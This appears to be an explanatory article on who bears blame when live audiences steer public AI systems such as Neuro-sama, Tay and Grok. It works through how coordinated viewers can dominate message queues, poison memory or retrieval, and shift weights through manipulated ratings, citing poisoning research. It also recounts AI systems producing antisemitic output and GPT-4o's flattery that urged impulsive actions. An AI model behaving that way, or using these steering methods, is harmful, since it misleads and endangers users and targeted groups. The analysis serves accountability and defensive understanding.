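# Who is responsible when a live audience steers a deployed AI model

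## What is an audience-steered model?

An audience-steered model is an AI model that runs in public and changes its behavior in response to what viewers send it. For example, a cartoon character on a video stream answers questions that viewers type into a chat window. A chatbot on a social network replies when someone tags it in a post, and thousands of strangers can read the reply and tag it again. Some agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing or sending email, also take requests from a crowd. All of these are deployed models, meaning trained models that run in products the public can use.

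Most of this is harmless, and on many channels it is the whole attraction. But crowds have also pushed such systems into hateful or costly behaviour, and afterwards people disagree about who was at fault. Several parties contributed, and working out what each one did requires some knowledge of how a model uses the text it receives.

### Context and system prompts

A language model continues text. Its developer (whoever trained it) has adjusted billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the program predicts well what comes next in an enormous collection of writing, and has usually trained it further to hold a conversation. From then on the model works from its context, which is all the text it has in front of it when it produces its next output. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It picks one, adds it to the end of the text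 and runs the calculation again. In symbols, the model keeps computing

P(next token | context)

where the bar means "given". The weights settle how the calculation goes, and in most products they stay the same from one message to the next. The context changes all the time.

The same model can behave in very different ways depending on its context. If the context opens with an instruction to act as a patient chess coach and someone types "I lost again", the model will likely ask about the game. If the instruction is to play a rude game-show host, the same model, with no retraining, will likely reply with an insult. Adding twenty messages from viewers cheering the insult makes a second one more likely, because the context now resembles the transcript of a show where the host is cruel and the crowd loves it.

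The opening instruction in that example is a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the model reads before any audience input. The operator is whoever sets the system up and puts it before the public. Even a formatting rule in a system prompt can give users some control. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quoted a line from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, about leaving out bullet points and bold type whenever the person asks. Lawfare also pointed out that system prompts can change rapidly and that some companies keep theirs private. An outsider who sees a public chatbot turn nasty overnight therefore can't easily tell whether the audience or the operator caused it.

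Training shapes a model's behaviour as well as the prompt. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes how a user got Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic had used the document in training and later published a full version. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour may not always match the company's intentions. The operator and the audience are therefore steering a model that already has tendencies, which even its developer knows imperfectly.

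An audience's influence can also last after the event ends. Some systems have persistent memory, which stores notes from earlier exchanges and puts them back into the context later. Some developers also use feedback training, which updates the model itself from users' messages, ratings or reactions.

### An audience compared with a single user

The audience is everyone who watches a system in public and can send it input while it runs. Audience steering happens when their input changes the running system's behaviour. Many people contribute, the output is public, and each output prompts the next input.

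A person alone with a chatbot also steers it, by insisting, rephrasing or playing along, and each reply affects their next question. But the same person writes all the messages and reads all the answers. If they talk the chatbot into an insult, it mostly affects them, and the log shows who asked for it. On a stream, forty people might each type a line. The system responds to two or three of them, and everyone sees the response, including viewers who have typed nothing. One of those viewers may then try a stronger version of what worked, so the tenth exchange can be much worse than the first without anyone having planned it.

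Crowds can egg on human performers such as comedians, but the closest human comparison is the VTuber, a streamer who appears on screen as an animated avatar. A performer, called the *nakanohito* or "person inside", controls a human VTuber's avatar. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* that an AI VTuber has no such person behind it. This absence matters for blame, because when a chat goads a human VTuber into saying something vile, the performer who said it is the obvious person to consider first, whatever one thinks of the chat.

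### The four parties

In its guidance for its own models, Anthropic distinguishes itself as the developer, the operators who build on its API (the interface through which other people's software uses the model) and the end users. In a public show, the end users are the audience, and there is also a platform, the service that carries the system and its audience. The four roles are therefore audience, operator, developer and platform, and one person or company can hold several of them.

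The best-known AI streamer is Neuro-sama, which appears on Twitch, a site where people broadcast live video, often of video games, while viewers type in a chat. A British programmer who goes by Vedal built the first version in 2018 to play the rhythm game osu!, with no voice or face. He relaunched it on 19 December 2022. A few weeks later, the technology site Hackaday reported that the new version used a free sample avatar, an anime-style voice and a large language model to talk with the chat, and that a team of people moderated both the character and its viewers. According to the channel's description, quoted in Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch’s Most-Subscribed Channel*, the character runs in the Unity game engine and the AI systems are written in Python.

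Neuro-sama had a little over 50,000 followers when Hackaday wrote. Tubefilter (2026), a news site about online video, put the figure at nearly a million in January 2026. It has since passed a million, and Neuro-sama has another 1.1 million followers on the Chinese site Bilibili. On 2 January 2026 the channel had more than 162,000 active subscribers, the most on Twitch, though that number needs care because viewers can buy subscriptions for one another. Jynxzi, a human streamer the channel had overtaken, marvelled on air at "158,000 gifted subs". He was back in first place by 26 January with about 82,000 subscribers, according to *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* (Horetski, 2026).

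The viewers are the audience, Vedal is the operator and Twitch is the platform. The developer is harder to identify. Vedal has declined to explain how the speech model works, but he said in an early interview that he had begun to curate its training data by hand, which makes him at least partly the developer. If he started with a model that someone else had trained, as small projects commonly do, there is another developer who isn't publicly known.

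The platform may also have more than one role. Amazon owns Twitch, and Gil (2026) reported in *Twitch Adds Setting Letting Users Opt Out of AI Training* that Amazon may train its generative models on material from Twitch channels, including stream chats, unless users opt out. The chat messages a viewer sends to Neuro-sama may therefore also help train an unrelated Amazon model.

There are many smaller AI streamers like Neuro-sama. Design Observer's *Synthetic ‘Vtubers’ rock Twitch* (2026) cites an estimate of thousands, though it warns that no reliable count exists. Usually, the channel's owner builds a persona, the stable character that the model presents, and lets it take over the stream. One human streamer told the magazine of an informal rule that the host should be present about 30 percent of the time, but nobody checks whether hosts follow it.

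Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is the opposite case. Users tag it in a public post, and it replies in public. The AI company xAI trained it. According to Social Media Today, X became part of xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). One corporate group is therefore developer, operator and platform, and only the audience is outside it. Control of the group is also concentrated, since Musk held 84.3 percent of SpaceX's voting rights as of June 2026, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

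The audience is also far larger than any streamer's. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, as reported by Social Media Today, X has about 550 million users and Grok about 117 million a month. In the same filing, the company presented Grok's continuous access to X, with some 350 million posts a day, as an advantage over competitors. The company is therefore advertising to investors the same openness that lets a crowd steer Grok, which will make it awkward to treat the crowd's influence as an intrusion when something goes wrong.

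### Ordinary participation and coordinated steering

On a channel like Neuro-sama's, audience steering is a large part of what the operator sells, so it would be a mistake to think of it as a kind of attack. Neuro-sama's name came from a viewer's suggestion. Ye and colleagues surveyed 334 of its fans, interviewed 12 and analysed logs of the live chat. They found that the unpredictable exchanges between the community and the AI first drew people in, and that fans gave money partly to shape what happened on stream. For instance, a paid message can introduce the next question. The study recruited through fan groups, and over half of those surveyed watched almost daily, so the findings may not apply to casual viewers. But enthusiasts write many of the messages and give much of the money.

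The operator is sometimes the target of the jokes, which is part of how the show is meant to work. According to one account that Tubefilter quoted, each considerable upgrade to the characters' memory lets them do things like nickname Vedal, the operator, "mosquito" and keep the joke going for weeks.

Coordinated steering is audience steering by people who act together towards an agreed result. It can be innocent, as when a chat agrees to badger the character into singing a particular song. It becomes a problem when the agreed result is something the operator did not want, such as a slur, a leaked secret or a payment to a stranger. Design Observer describes how some of Neuro-sama's followers bought most of the space on a public digital artboard meant to show the work of many human creators. They were not steering a model, but fans who can organise to do that could presumably also flood a chat.

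In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Two hundred people who each add a little encouragement can, without planning to, get the same slur from the model that an organised group would have aimed for. Also, if the operator designed the persona to be rude and chaotic, viewers have to guess where the joke is supposed to stop, and an operator who earns money from the chaos has some reason not to tell them.

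### The puzzle

In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced that an AI version of himself would broadcast around the clock on Kick, a rival to Twitch. He said it ran on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and the services of Higgsfield, an AI video company. Before going to bed he asked his viewers, "don't make me do anything that can jail me" (Ocho, 2026, *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*). He was joking, but the request presupposes that viewers could make the AI commit an offence while he slept, and that he would be held responsible for it.

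It is unclear what ran that night. Facing a backlash, N3on said "it's not AI". He also said that he had been "presented" with the opportunity and that "they" were fixing a few things, so someone else may have done much of the operating. If the announcement was accurate, though, four separate parties held the four roles. Suppose the AI version had then made a criminal threat.

The viewers could say that they only typed into a chat that invited them to, and that no single message would have steered the model. N3on could say that he had asked them not to steer it. OpenAI could say that it trained a general-purpose model and had no part in putting it in front of a crowd of hecklers all night. Kick could say that it hosts many channels and wrote none of the words. All of these statements might be true. The audience wrote the messages that steered the model, the operator let those messages reach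 it, the developer trained a model that could be steered this way, and the platform brought them all together. A model has to respond to its context to answer anyone, so its susceptibility to steering is not simply a flaw that the developer forgot to fix.

Grok's operator can hardly blame the developer or the platform, because all three belong to the same group. The operator and the users can still blame each other. It is hard to say how much each excuse should reduce a party's responsibility, and whether the responsibility that remains is enough to account for the harm.

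## How do viewers' messages change what the model does?

A viewer's message can influence a model in four ways. The operator's software can put it directly in the model's context or save it in a persistent memory. It can stay on the platform as a public post and turn up in a later search. Or the developer can use it to train the next version of the model. These routes differ in how long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches, and both matter for blame. A viewer who gets one rude reply out of a streamed character has done much less than a viewer who changes how it talks to everyone for a month, even if both typed the same words.

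### Messages in the context

The operator's software collects messages from the stream's chat, picks one or a few, and pastes them into the model's context below the system prompt, usually with the viewers' usernames. The model writes a reply, and a speech program turns it into sound. The software adds the reply to the context too, then repeats the process with new messages.

Viewers' messages don't change the model's weights, so a message's direct effect ends when it leaves the context. Contexts have a maximum length, and operators may keep them well below it because long contexts cost more and slow replies. Suppose an operator keeps the latest 8,000 tokens. If a message and its reply together take up 100 tokens, the context holds 80 exchanges. If the character answers someone every 20 seconds, each message leaves the context after about 27 minutes.

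A viewer's message can still influence the model after it drops out of the context, because the context also contains the model's replies. If a viewer persuades the character to call itself Captain, the name may appear in dozens of replies by the time the original message is gone, and the model will probably continue the pattern. Viewers who like the joke will also repeat it. The habit lasts until something displaces it or the operator clears the context, and anyone who checks only the last half hour of text won't find the person who started it.

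Viewers' messages in the model's context affect everyone watching that stream and nobody else. Other products that run on the same model have separate contexts, so their users see no change.

Neuro-sama's viewers often send it questions and commands. Ye and colleagues collected 550,628 chat messages from eight of its streams, about 20.6 hours, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. On a sample, the sorting model agreed closely with a human coder. Questions and commands were the largest category, at 26 percent, slightly ahead of general reactions such as "lol". In the chats of two human VTubers with a similar style, reactions were the largest category.

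### Memory that viewers share

A viewer's message that is saved to persistent memory can return to the model's context long after the exchange, whenever a related subject comes up. Its effect lasts until someone deletes or overwrites the stored note, which may never happen.

Who else a false note in the model's memory affects depends on the operator's design. A personal assistant would normally keep separate notes for each user, so a false note mostly affects the person who caused it. A streamed character talks to everyone at once, and its running jokes only work if they carry over from one viewer to the next, so it makes sense to keep one memory for all viewers. Neuro-sama's habit of calling its operator "mosquito" for weeks depended on this kind of memory. Ye and colleagues describe an exchange in which a viewer paid to ask, "What do you remember about me?", and the character started a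 segment asking viewers for their birthdays. If the software saved the answers, the character could repeat them on a stream that none of those viewers was watching.

The same persistence makes a harmful note worse than a harmful message. Suppose a viewer convinces a character that a rival streamer is a thief, and the software saves the claim. Three weeks later, a newcomer asks an innocent question about the rival, and the character calls the rival a thief. Nothing in that evening's chat explains why. The operator could delete the note, but only if they knew it existed.

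### Retrieval of the crowd's own posts

Some systems search for material before they answer, a step called retrieval. When someone asks a chatbot on a social network about a news event, its software can search for matching posts and put several of them in the model's context with the question. The people who wrote those posts influence the answer even though they weren't addressing the model and may not know it exists.

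The effect lasts as long as the posts stay up and the search keeps ranking them near the top. It reaches anyone who asks a related question, so it can affect many more conversations than a message on one stream. xAI said that X users' posts contributed to Grok's failure in July 2025.

A few dozen people can't write most of the posts about a general election, but they can easily write most of the posts about an obscure local official or a phrase they just invented. If the model's search returns ten posts and the group wrote eight of them, the model has little else to work from. A public chatbot's replies are also posts, so a later search may return one alongside the posts that prompted it, which makes the group's claim seem to have another supporter.

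### Feedback training

Feedback training is the only one of the four routes in which the developer changes the model's weights. The developer discards some of what users sent and turns the rest into training examples or a reward, a numerical score for a reply. A training program then adjusts the weights so that replies with high scores become more likely. The developer tests the new version and releases it.

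Feedback training takes too long to help someone who wants a laugh on tonight's stream. But its effect lasts until the developer trains it away or returns to an older version, and it reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who have never heard of the stream.

In April 2025 ChatGPT users unintentionally helped to change its personality through their ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse, but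 had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which softened the behaviour quickly because the prompt is part of the model's context. To undo the change to the weights, OpenAI had to restore the previous version. It began doing so on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

Users had not coordinated their ratings. They sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and the developer added up those preferences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. They all shared one default personality, so people who had never rated a reply got the flattery too. OpenAI released the update because its automated tests had looked good and the few users who tried it early had liked it, even though some of its expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. It later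 described this decision as "the wrong call" and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". That seems right, because someone who rates one reply cannot know how a company will weigh that rating against everything else.

### How the system chooses among thousands of messages

The Neuro-sama logs average about 445 chat messages a minute. A character that answered three a minute would ignore more than 99 percent of them. The operator has to choose a rule for selecting messages, such as random choice, order of arrival, a vote or priority for people who pay.

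Suppose a stream has 10,000 viewers, and 200 of them (2 percent) have agreed to make the character say something the operator wouldn't want. They post five times as often as everyone else. For every 9,800 messages from the other viewers there are then 1,000 from the group, so the group writes 1,000 of every 10,800 messages, or 9.3 percent. If the system answers 20 messages drawn at random, the chance that none of them comes from the group is 0.907 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.14. So

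P(at least one from the group) = 1 − (1 − 0.093)^20 ≈ 0.86

On average, the group gets nearly two of the 20 answers. After 60 answers, the chance that it has been picked at least once is 99.7 percent. The model may still decline the request, but the group can keep trying, and everyone watching can see which wording came closest to working. Much of the group's advantage comes from posting so often. If the software drew 20 viewers at random instead of 20 messages, the chance would fall to 33 percent.

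In September 2026 the independent developer Pieter Levels launched Infinite Slop, a live video stream on which viewers typed what they wanted to see next. According to 吳's report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, *AI廢片安價開台！萬人線上亂點菜 下一幕全看聊天室講什麼* (2026), the system queued requests and generated one clip of about 15 seconds at a time, each meant to continue from the one before. On the first day 37,000 people were watching at once, and if each had made one request, the queue would have taken more than six days to play.

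A queue that takes requests strictly in order gives the group the same 9.3 percent of answers, on average, as a random draw. But if all 200 members post at the same moment, they can get up to 200 places in a row, which is 50 minutes of video at 15 seconds each. A run like that steers the video more than 200 scattered clips would, because each clip builds on the last. Small audiences are even easier to dominate. Infinite Slop's audience had fallen below 100 by the time of 吳's report, and at that size one persistent person could fill much of the queue.

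Twitch Plays Pokémon, which began on 12 February 2014, used a script, not an AI model. An anonymous Australian programmer wrote it to pass commands such as "left" or "start" from a Twitch chat to a Pokémon game. At first every valid command counted, a system later called "anarchy". Commands arrived faster than the game could process them, and a minority of viewers could seriously disrupt progress. Where the path ran along a ledge, viewers who kept typing "down" made the character jump off, and some of these stretches took hours to cross.

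Six days in, the programmer added "democracy". The script now counted the commands that arrived over a period, usually 30 seconds, and carried out only the most popular. Many players hated it and protested by voting for "start9", which opened and closed the pause menu nine times. The programmer then let players vote on which system to use. Democracy required a supermajority, and anarchy a simple majority. Players finished the game on 1 March, after more than 16 days, and Twitch estimated that 1.16 million people had taken part.

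A vote changes the odds for the group of 200, but how much depends on what the software counts and how many options there are.

| | One vote per viewer | One vote per message |
|---|---|---|
| The group's votes | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 1,000 of 10,800 (9.3%) |
| Largest majority of the other votes it can overturn, with two options | about 51 to 49 | about 55 to 45 |
| Equally popular rival options needed for its choice to win | 50 | 10 |

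Suppose 200 of 10,000 viewers vote together to make the character say a slur. In a two-way vote, they lose badly if nearly everyone else is against it, but the vote is much weaker protection when the others don't care. If the other 9,800 viewers each voted by tossing a coin, the two sides would usually finish within a couple of hundred votes of each other, and the group would win about 98 percent of the time. Low turnout also helps the group. If only a tenth of the other viewers vote, the 200 make up 17 percent of the voters.

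A small group that votes together gains the most when other viewers split their votes among many options. If 9,800 other viewers divide evenly among 50 suggestions, each suggestion gets 196 votes and a group of 200 wins, although 98 percent of viewers wanted something else. Real votes are rarely so even, and one popular suggestion would easily beat the group. Still, a chat where anyone can propose anything is closer to this split than to a vote between two options. The "start9" protesters had a similar advantage, since players who wanted to make progress could divide their votes among commands such as "right", "right2" and "right3".

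If the system answers paid messages first, the group no longer needs 200 people. One member can pay to put a message ahead of all unpaid ones. If no one else paid, 20 paid messages would take all 20 answers.

Ye and colleagues found 838 paid messages in their Neuro-sama logs, about 41 an hour, or one for every 657 ordinary chat messages. If a character answered three messages a minute and always took paid ones first, paid messages would get about 23 percent of its answers. Only 1.59 percent of the people who chatted also paid, less than the 2 percent in the example. Joining this minority was also cheap, since the average payer spent about $14 over the streams in the sample if they subscribed to the channel and $16 if they didn't.

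Ye and colleagues classed 85 percent of the paid messages as attempts to direct the stream, for instance with a question or an instruction. On the two human VTubers' channels, more than half of the paid messages were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. A model classified the messages from video clips, and one of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with the model every time. The 85 percent figure counts attempts, some of which may have failed.

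### How small a group can change the weights

When a model is trained on viewers' feedback, that feedback has to make up enough of the training data to affect what the model learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how much is enough for a classifier, a program that assigns labels to items. In their setup, a company trains a classifier on data from a large population, and some of those people agree to alter their data in the same way so that the classifier learns to give a certain label to anything with a certain mark, called the signal. For example, job seekers might put an unusual character throughout their résumés so that the classifier learns to label any résumé containing it "software developer".

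Hardt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the group's success. In the form in which Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it, the bound is

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε)

- S(α) is the success rate, meaning the chance that an ordinary item gets the target label once someone adds the signal to it.
- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal.
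- Δ measures the competition from other labels. Among other people's items with the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the target label. It is 0 if the target label is already the likeliest and close to 1 if another label almost always applies.
- ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one for its training data. A perfect classifier has an ε of 0.

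For a perfect classifier, the last fraction equals Δ. The quantity (1 − α)ξ/α is the number of ordinary items that contain the signal, divided by the number of items the group altered. Suppose the group alters 125 résumés out of 25,000 and the signal appears in 12 of the others. The ratio is about 0.1, so the group succeeds at least 90 percent of the time even with the strongest competition (Δ = 1). If the signal already appeared in 125 other résumés, the ratio would be 1 and, with the same competition, the bound would guarantee nothing. The group therefore does best with a signal that hardly anyone else uses, much as a group trying to influence retrieval does best with an obscure subject.

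By posting five times as often, the 200 viewers raise their share of the data from 2 percent to 9.3 percent. If their signal appears in 1 percent of other people's messages, the classifier is perfect and the signal faces the strongest competition, the minimum success rate that the bound guarantees rises from 51 percent to 90 percent.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with skills, and did this more than 2,000 times with different settings. In one version, the group inserted a rare dash-like symbol every 20 words and also changed the label on its résumés. It consistently controlled the model's output with less than 0.5 percent of the training data, fewer than 125 résumés. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about a tenth of the résumés that already had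 the target label, or 1 to 5 percent of all the data. It could then get the label among the model's predictions, but couldn't reliably make it the top one.

Whether viewers control only the text or also the label matters, because those who can rate replies as well as type have something closer to control of the label. The longer Hardt and colleagues trained the model, the smaller the group needed to steer it.

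These groups followed their instructions perfectly, but crowds seldom do. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong symbol. When mistakes affected both the text and the label, the success rate of a group with 0.5 percent of the data fell from nearly 100 percent to below 60 percent as mistakes became more common. A group half that size with 10 percent of members erring did better than the full-sized group with 40 percent erring. Karan and colleagues also discuss earlier simulations in which two groups attached the same signal to different labels, and both did much worse. A chat whose members improvise or split into rival factions is therefore likely to affect training less than a small, disciplined group.

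Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, found that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share of the data, because members who pool more data can work out more accurately which strategy will succeed. They infer that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, showed that training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of each person's data hinder such groups.

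Chatbots differ greatly from résumé classifiers, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulated ratings on small chat models. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, 200 manipulated ratings among 2,000 raised the rate at which a model chose the false answer from 5 percent to as much as 65 percent. With false financial news, success depended mainly on the number of manipulated ratings, and adding thousands of honest ones did little to reduce their effect. This is consistent with the bound for classifiers, in which ordinary data reduces a group's influence only where it contains the group's signal.

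The effect was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. With 5,000 of 10,000 ratings manipulated, false content appeared in only 16 percent of open-ended answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 percent of answers after far fewer manipulated ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that encouraging something a model can already do is easier than teaching it a new falsehood. If that holds for larger models, an audience's ratings would be more likely to bring out rudeness or flattery that a model is already capable of than to teach it an invented fact. However, the experiments used small open-weight models, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't test.

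## What happened when crowds changed what public chatbots said and drew?

In an experiment, researchers decide how many people manipulate a model and can compare it with one that nobody manipulated. After a public failure, there may be little evidence besides screenshots, deleted posts and statements from an operator with a reason to avoid blame. Five failures left enough evidence to compare. Four involved systems that accepted input from viewers. The fifth involved an animated sitcom that seems to have run without viewer input, so it is a useful comparison.

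### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone could tweet at it and get a public reply. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). If users told Tay to "repeat after me", it tweeted whatever they wrote next.

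Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, noticed Tay the same day. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced a thread about the bot on /pol/, a section popular with people who enjoy provoking the mainstream, and cited evidence that Twitter users were exploiting the repeat function. A later account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's Twitter account within hours of the release and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

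Tay was soon praising Hitler and encouraging a race war. The Verge's report, also in the AI Incident Database, attributed many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets to copying what users dictated, though not some of the weirder ones. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case, gives a less clear example. A user tweeted that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and added, "I don't really know but it seems likely." Soon afterwards Tay tweeted the accusation as fact. Because Tay left out the hedge, it wasn't simply repeating that tweet, though it may have been repeating someone else's.

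Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, but Tay was posting about 100 a minute on average, and the company took it offline after less than 16 hours.

Microsoft explained Tay's bad replies in several ways. In an email quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), it called Tay a machine learning project and said the replies were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another email, quoted by Spokane Public Radio, it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In its apology of 25 March, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. It also said it had done "a lot of filtering" and stress tests before the launch. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that Tay had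 filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, but these safeguards evidently didn't cover Hitler.

The 4chan posts are good evidence that people tried to organise, but they don't show how many readers joined in or how many of the 96,000 tweets those readers caused. A single person could get Tay to post an offensive tweet by using its repeat function. The organising probably affected how many such tweets appeared and how fast.

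It is also uncertain whether Twitter taught Tay to be a Nazi, as the popular story says, because a bot can repeat a message in its context without learning anything. Microsoft said that Tay learned, but it isn't publicly known whether users' messages changed the bot's weights or a persistent memory, or whether the repeat function was built in.

The evidence on how much the audience mattered is mixed. Tay resembled Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot in China that had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. That suggests Tay's audience made a large difference, unless the two bots differed in ways Microsoft didn't describe. But when Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on a week later, the bot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, and nobody has connected that tweet to an organised group.

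### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama made its best-known remark on 28 December 2022, nine days after it returned to Twitch. According to Anime News Network (2023), someone in the chat asked during that day's stream what it thought about the Holocaust, and it replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it."

A clip of the answer spread online, as did one of the character claiming that women's rights didn't exist. Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) noted that viewers' questions ranged from innocent to trolling, and that the character often went long stretches without a hateful remark.

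Vedal told Kotaku that the controversial remarks arose because the character "tries to make witty and comical remarks about whatever is said in chat". He did not describe an attack. By his account, the persona he had designed was joking about subjects that viewers raised. He strengthened the filters so that the character would no longer talk about the Holocaust. He presented the hand-curated training data and the moderators, who now checked everything the character said, as further safeguards.

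Twitch gave the channel a two-week ban anyway, starting around 11 January 2023, two weeks after the remark. The stated reason was "hateful conduct". Vedal wrote to fans that he wasn't sure what it referred to and would appeal. Kotaku Australia, in *AI VTuber Banned For Hateful Conduct, Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars* (2023), couldn't identify the incident either, and Twitch didn't immediately respond to its questions.

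Twitch never confirmed the common claim that it banned Neuro-sama for denying the Holocaust. The claim is plausible, because Twitch's rules on hateful conduct prohibit denying a genocide. But Vedal had already changed the filters by the time of the ban, so either Twitch acted late on an old clip, or the character said something else that nobody has identified.

The crowd seems to have contributed little to the remark itself. One viewer asked one question, perhaps as bait, and the question as reported contained no false claim for the model to copy. Earlier chat messages could have influenced the model's tone, but there is no published log of its context at that moment.

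### Nothing, Forever

Four weeks after Neuro-sama's suspension began, Twitch imposed a similar one on *Nothing, Forever*, an endless animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* whose viewers don't appear to have steered it. A collective called Mismatch Media launched the show on 14 December 2022. According to *AI-Generated Sitcom Nothing, Forever Booted from Twitch*, its makers prompted Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, to write the dialogue, and other software turned the script into voices and animation. By February tens of thousands of people were watching at once, but the published accounts don't describe them giving the characters any lines.

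Late on Sunday 5 February 2023 the main character, Larry Feinberg, performed a stand-up routine full of transphobic remarks. According to an account from the Allard School of Law, he finished by saying "no one is laughing, so I'm going to stop". Twitch suspended the channel the next day for at least 14 days.

The makers first blamed a change of model. A staff member said Davinci had started failing, so the team switched to Curie, an older and less sophisticated OpenAI model, to keep the show running. "The switch to Curie was what resulted in the inappropriate text being generated," the staff member wrote, according to a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

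The makers later added a second cause, saying they had "mistakenly believed" that they were using OpenAI's moderation tools correctly, according to Shacknews' *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitter over transphobic jokes*. According to TechCrunch's report, carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitch suspends AI-generated Seinfeld parody over transphobic jokes*, the mistake came after the switch, when the team failed to connect the moderation tool to the new model properly. A weaker model may have been more likely to write the routine, but a working filter might have kept it off the air.

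Nobody has published a test of what Davinci would have written for the same scene, so the makers' claim about Curie rests mainly on timing. Shortly before the ban ended, they said they couldn't guarantee it wouldn't happen again, according to a copy of The Verge's report on The Verge Today.

Still, a model produced a hateful routine in front of a large live audience, apparently without any viewer asking for it. If viewers had been able to type suggestions that night, many people would have blamed them. So when an offensive reply follows a viewer's message, the order alone is weak evidence that the message caused the reply.

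### Grok on 8 July 2025

When an X user tagged Grok, its reply could draw on earlier posts in the thread. On 8 July 2025, one subject of these threads was an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes it as a troll account.

Grok's replies connected surnames like Steinberg with "extreme leftist activism" and used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When one user asked about 20th-century historical figures, Grok praised Hitler, and in other posts it called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some of the antisemitic and pro-Nazi material appeared without prompting.

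xAI later gave exact times. The page *Groks instructies* reproduces its full statement, which dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. The update had been active for 16 hours, and at least three of them passed after staff had noticed the problem.

Elon Musk and xAI both cited users' input when explaining Grok's behaviour. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Two days later, xAI apologised and said that old code had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

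The old code worked by adding a set of outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see whether the behaviour goes away. It identified three lines, which it called "operative":

- The bot should speak bluntly and not worry about offending the politically correct.
- It should work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its answer.
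- It should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without restating what the post already contained.

The instruction about tone fits xAI's explanation well. A model that must reflect the tone of a hateful thread is likely to write something hateful, and xAI said that this line made the bot stick to earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. The instruction to be engaging also fits, because agreeing with people tends to keep them engaged. But the line about giving offence pushes the bot towards offensive replies whatever users have posted, even in a polite thread. "Susceptible to existing X user posts" is therefore a fair summary of two of the three lines, and all three came from the operator.

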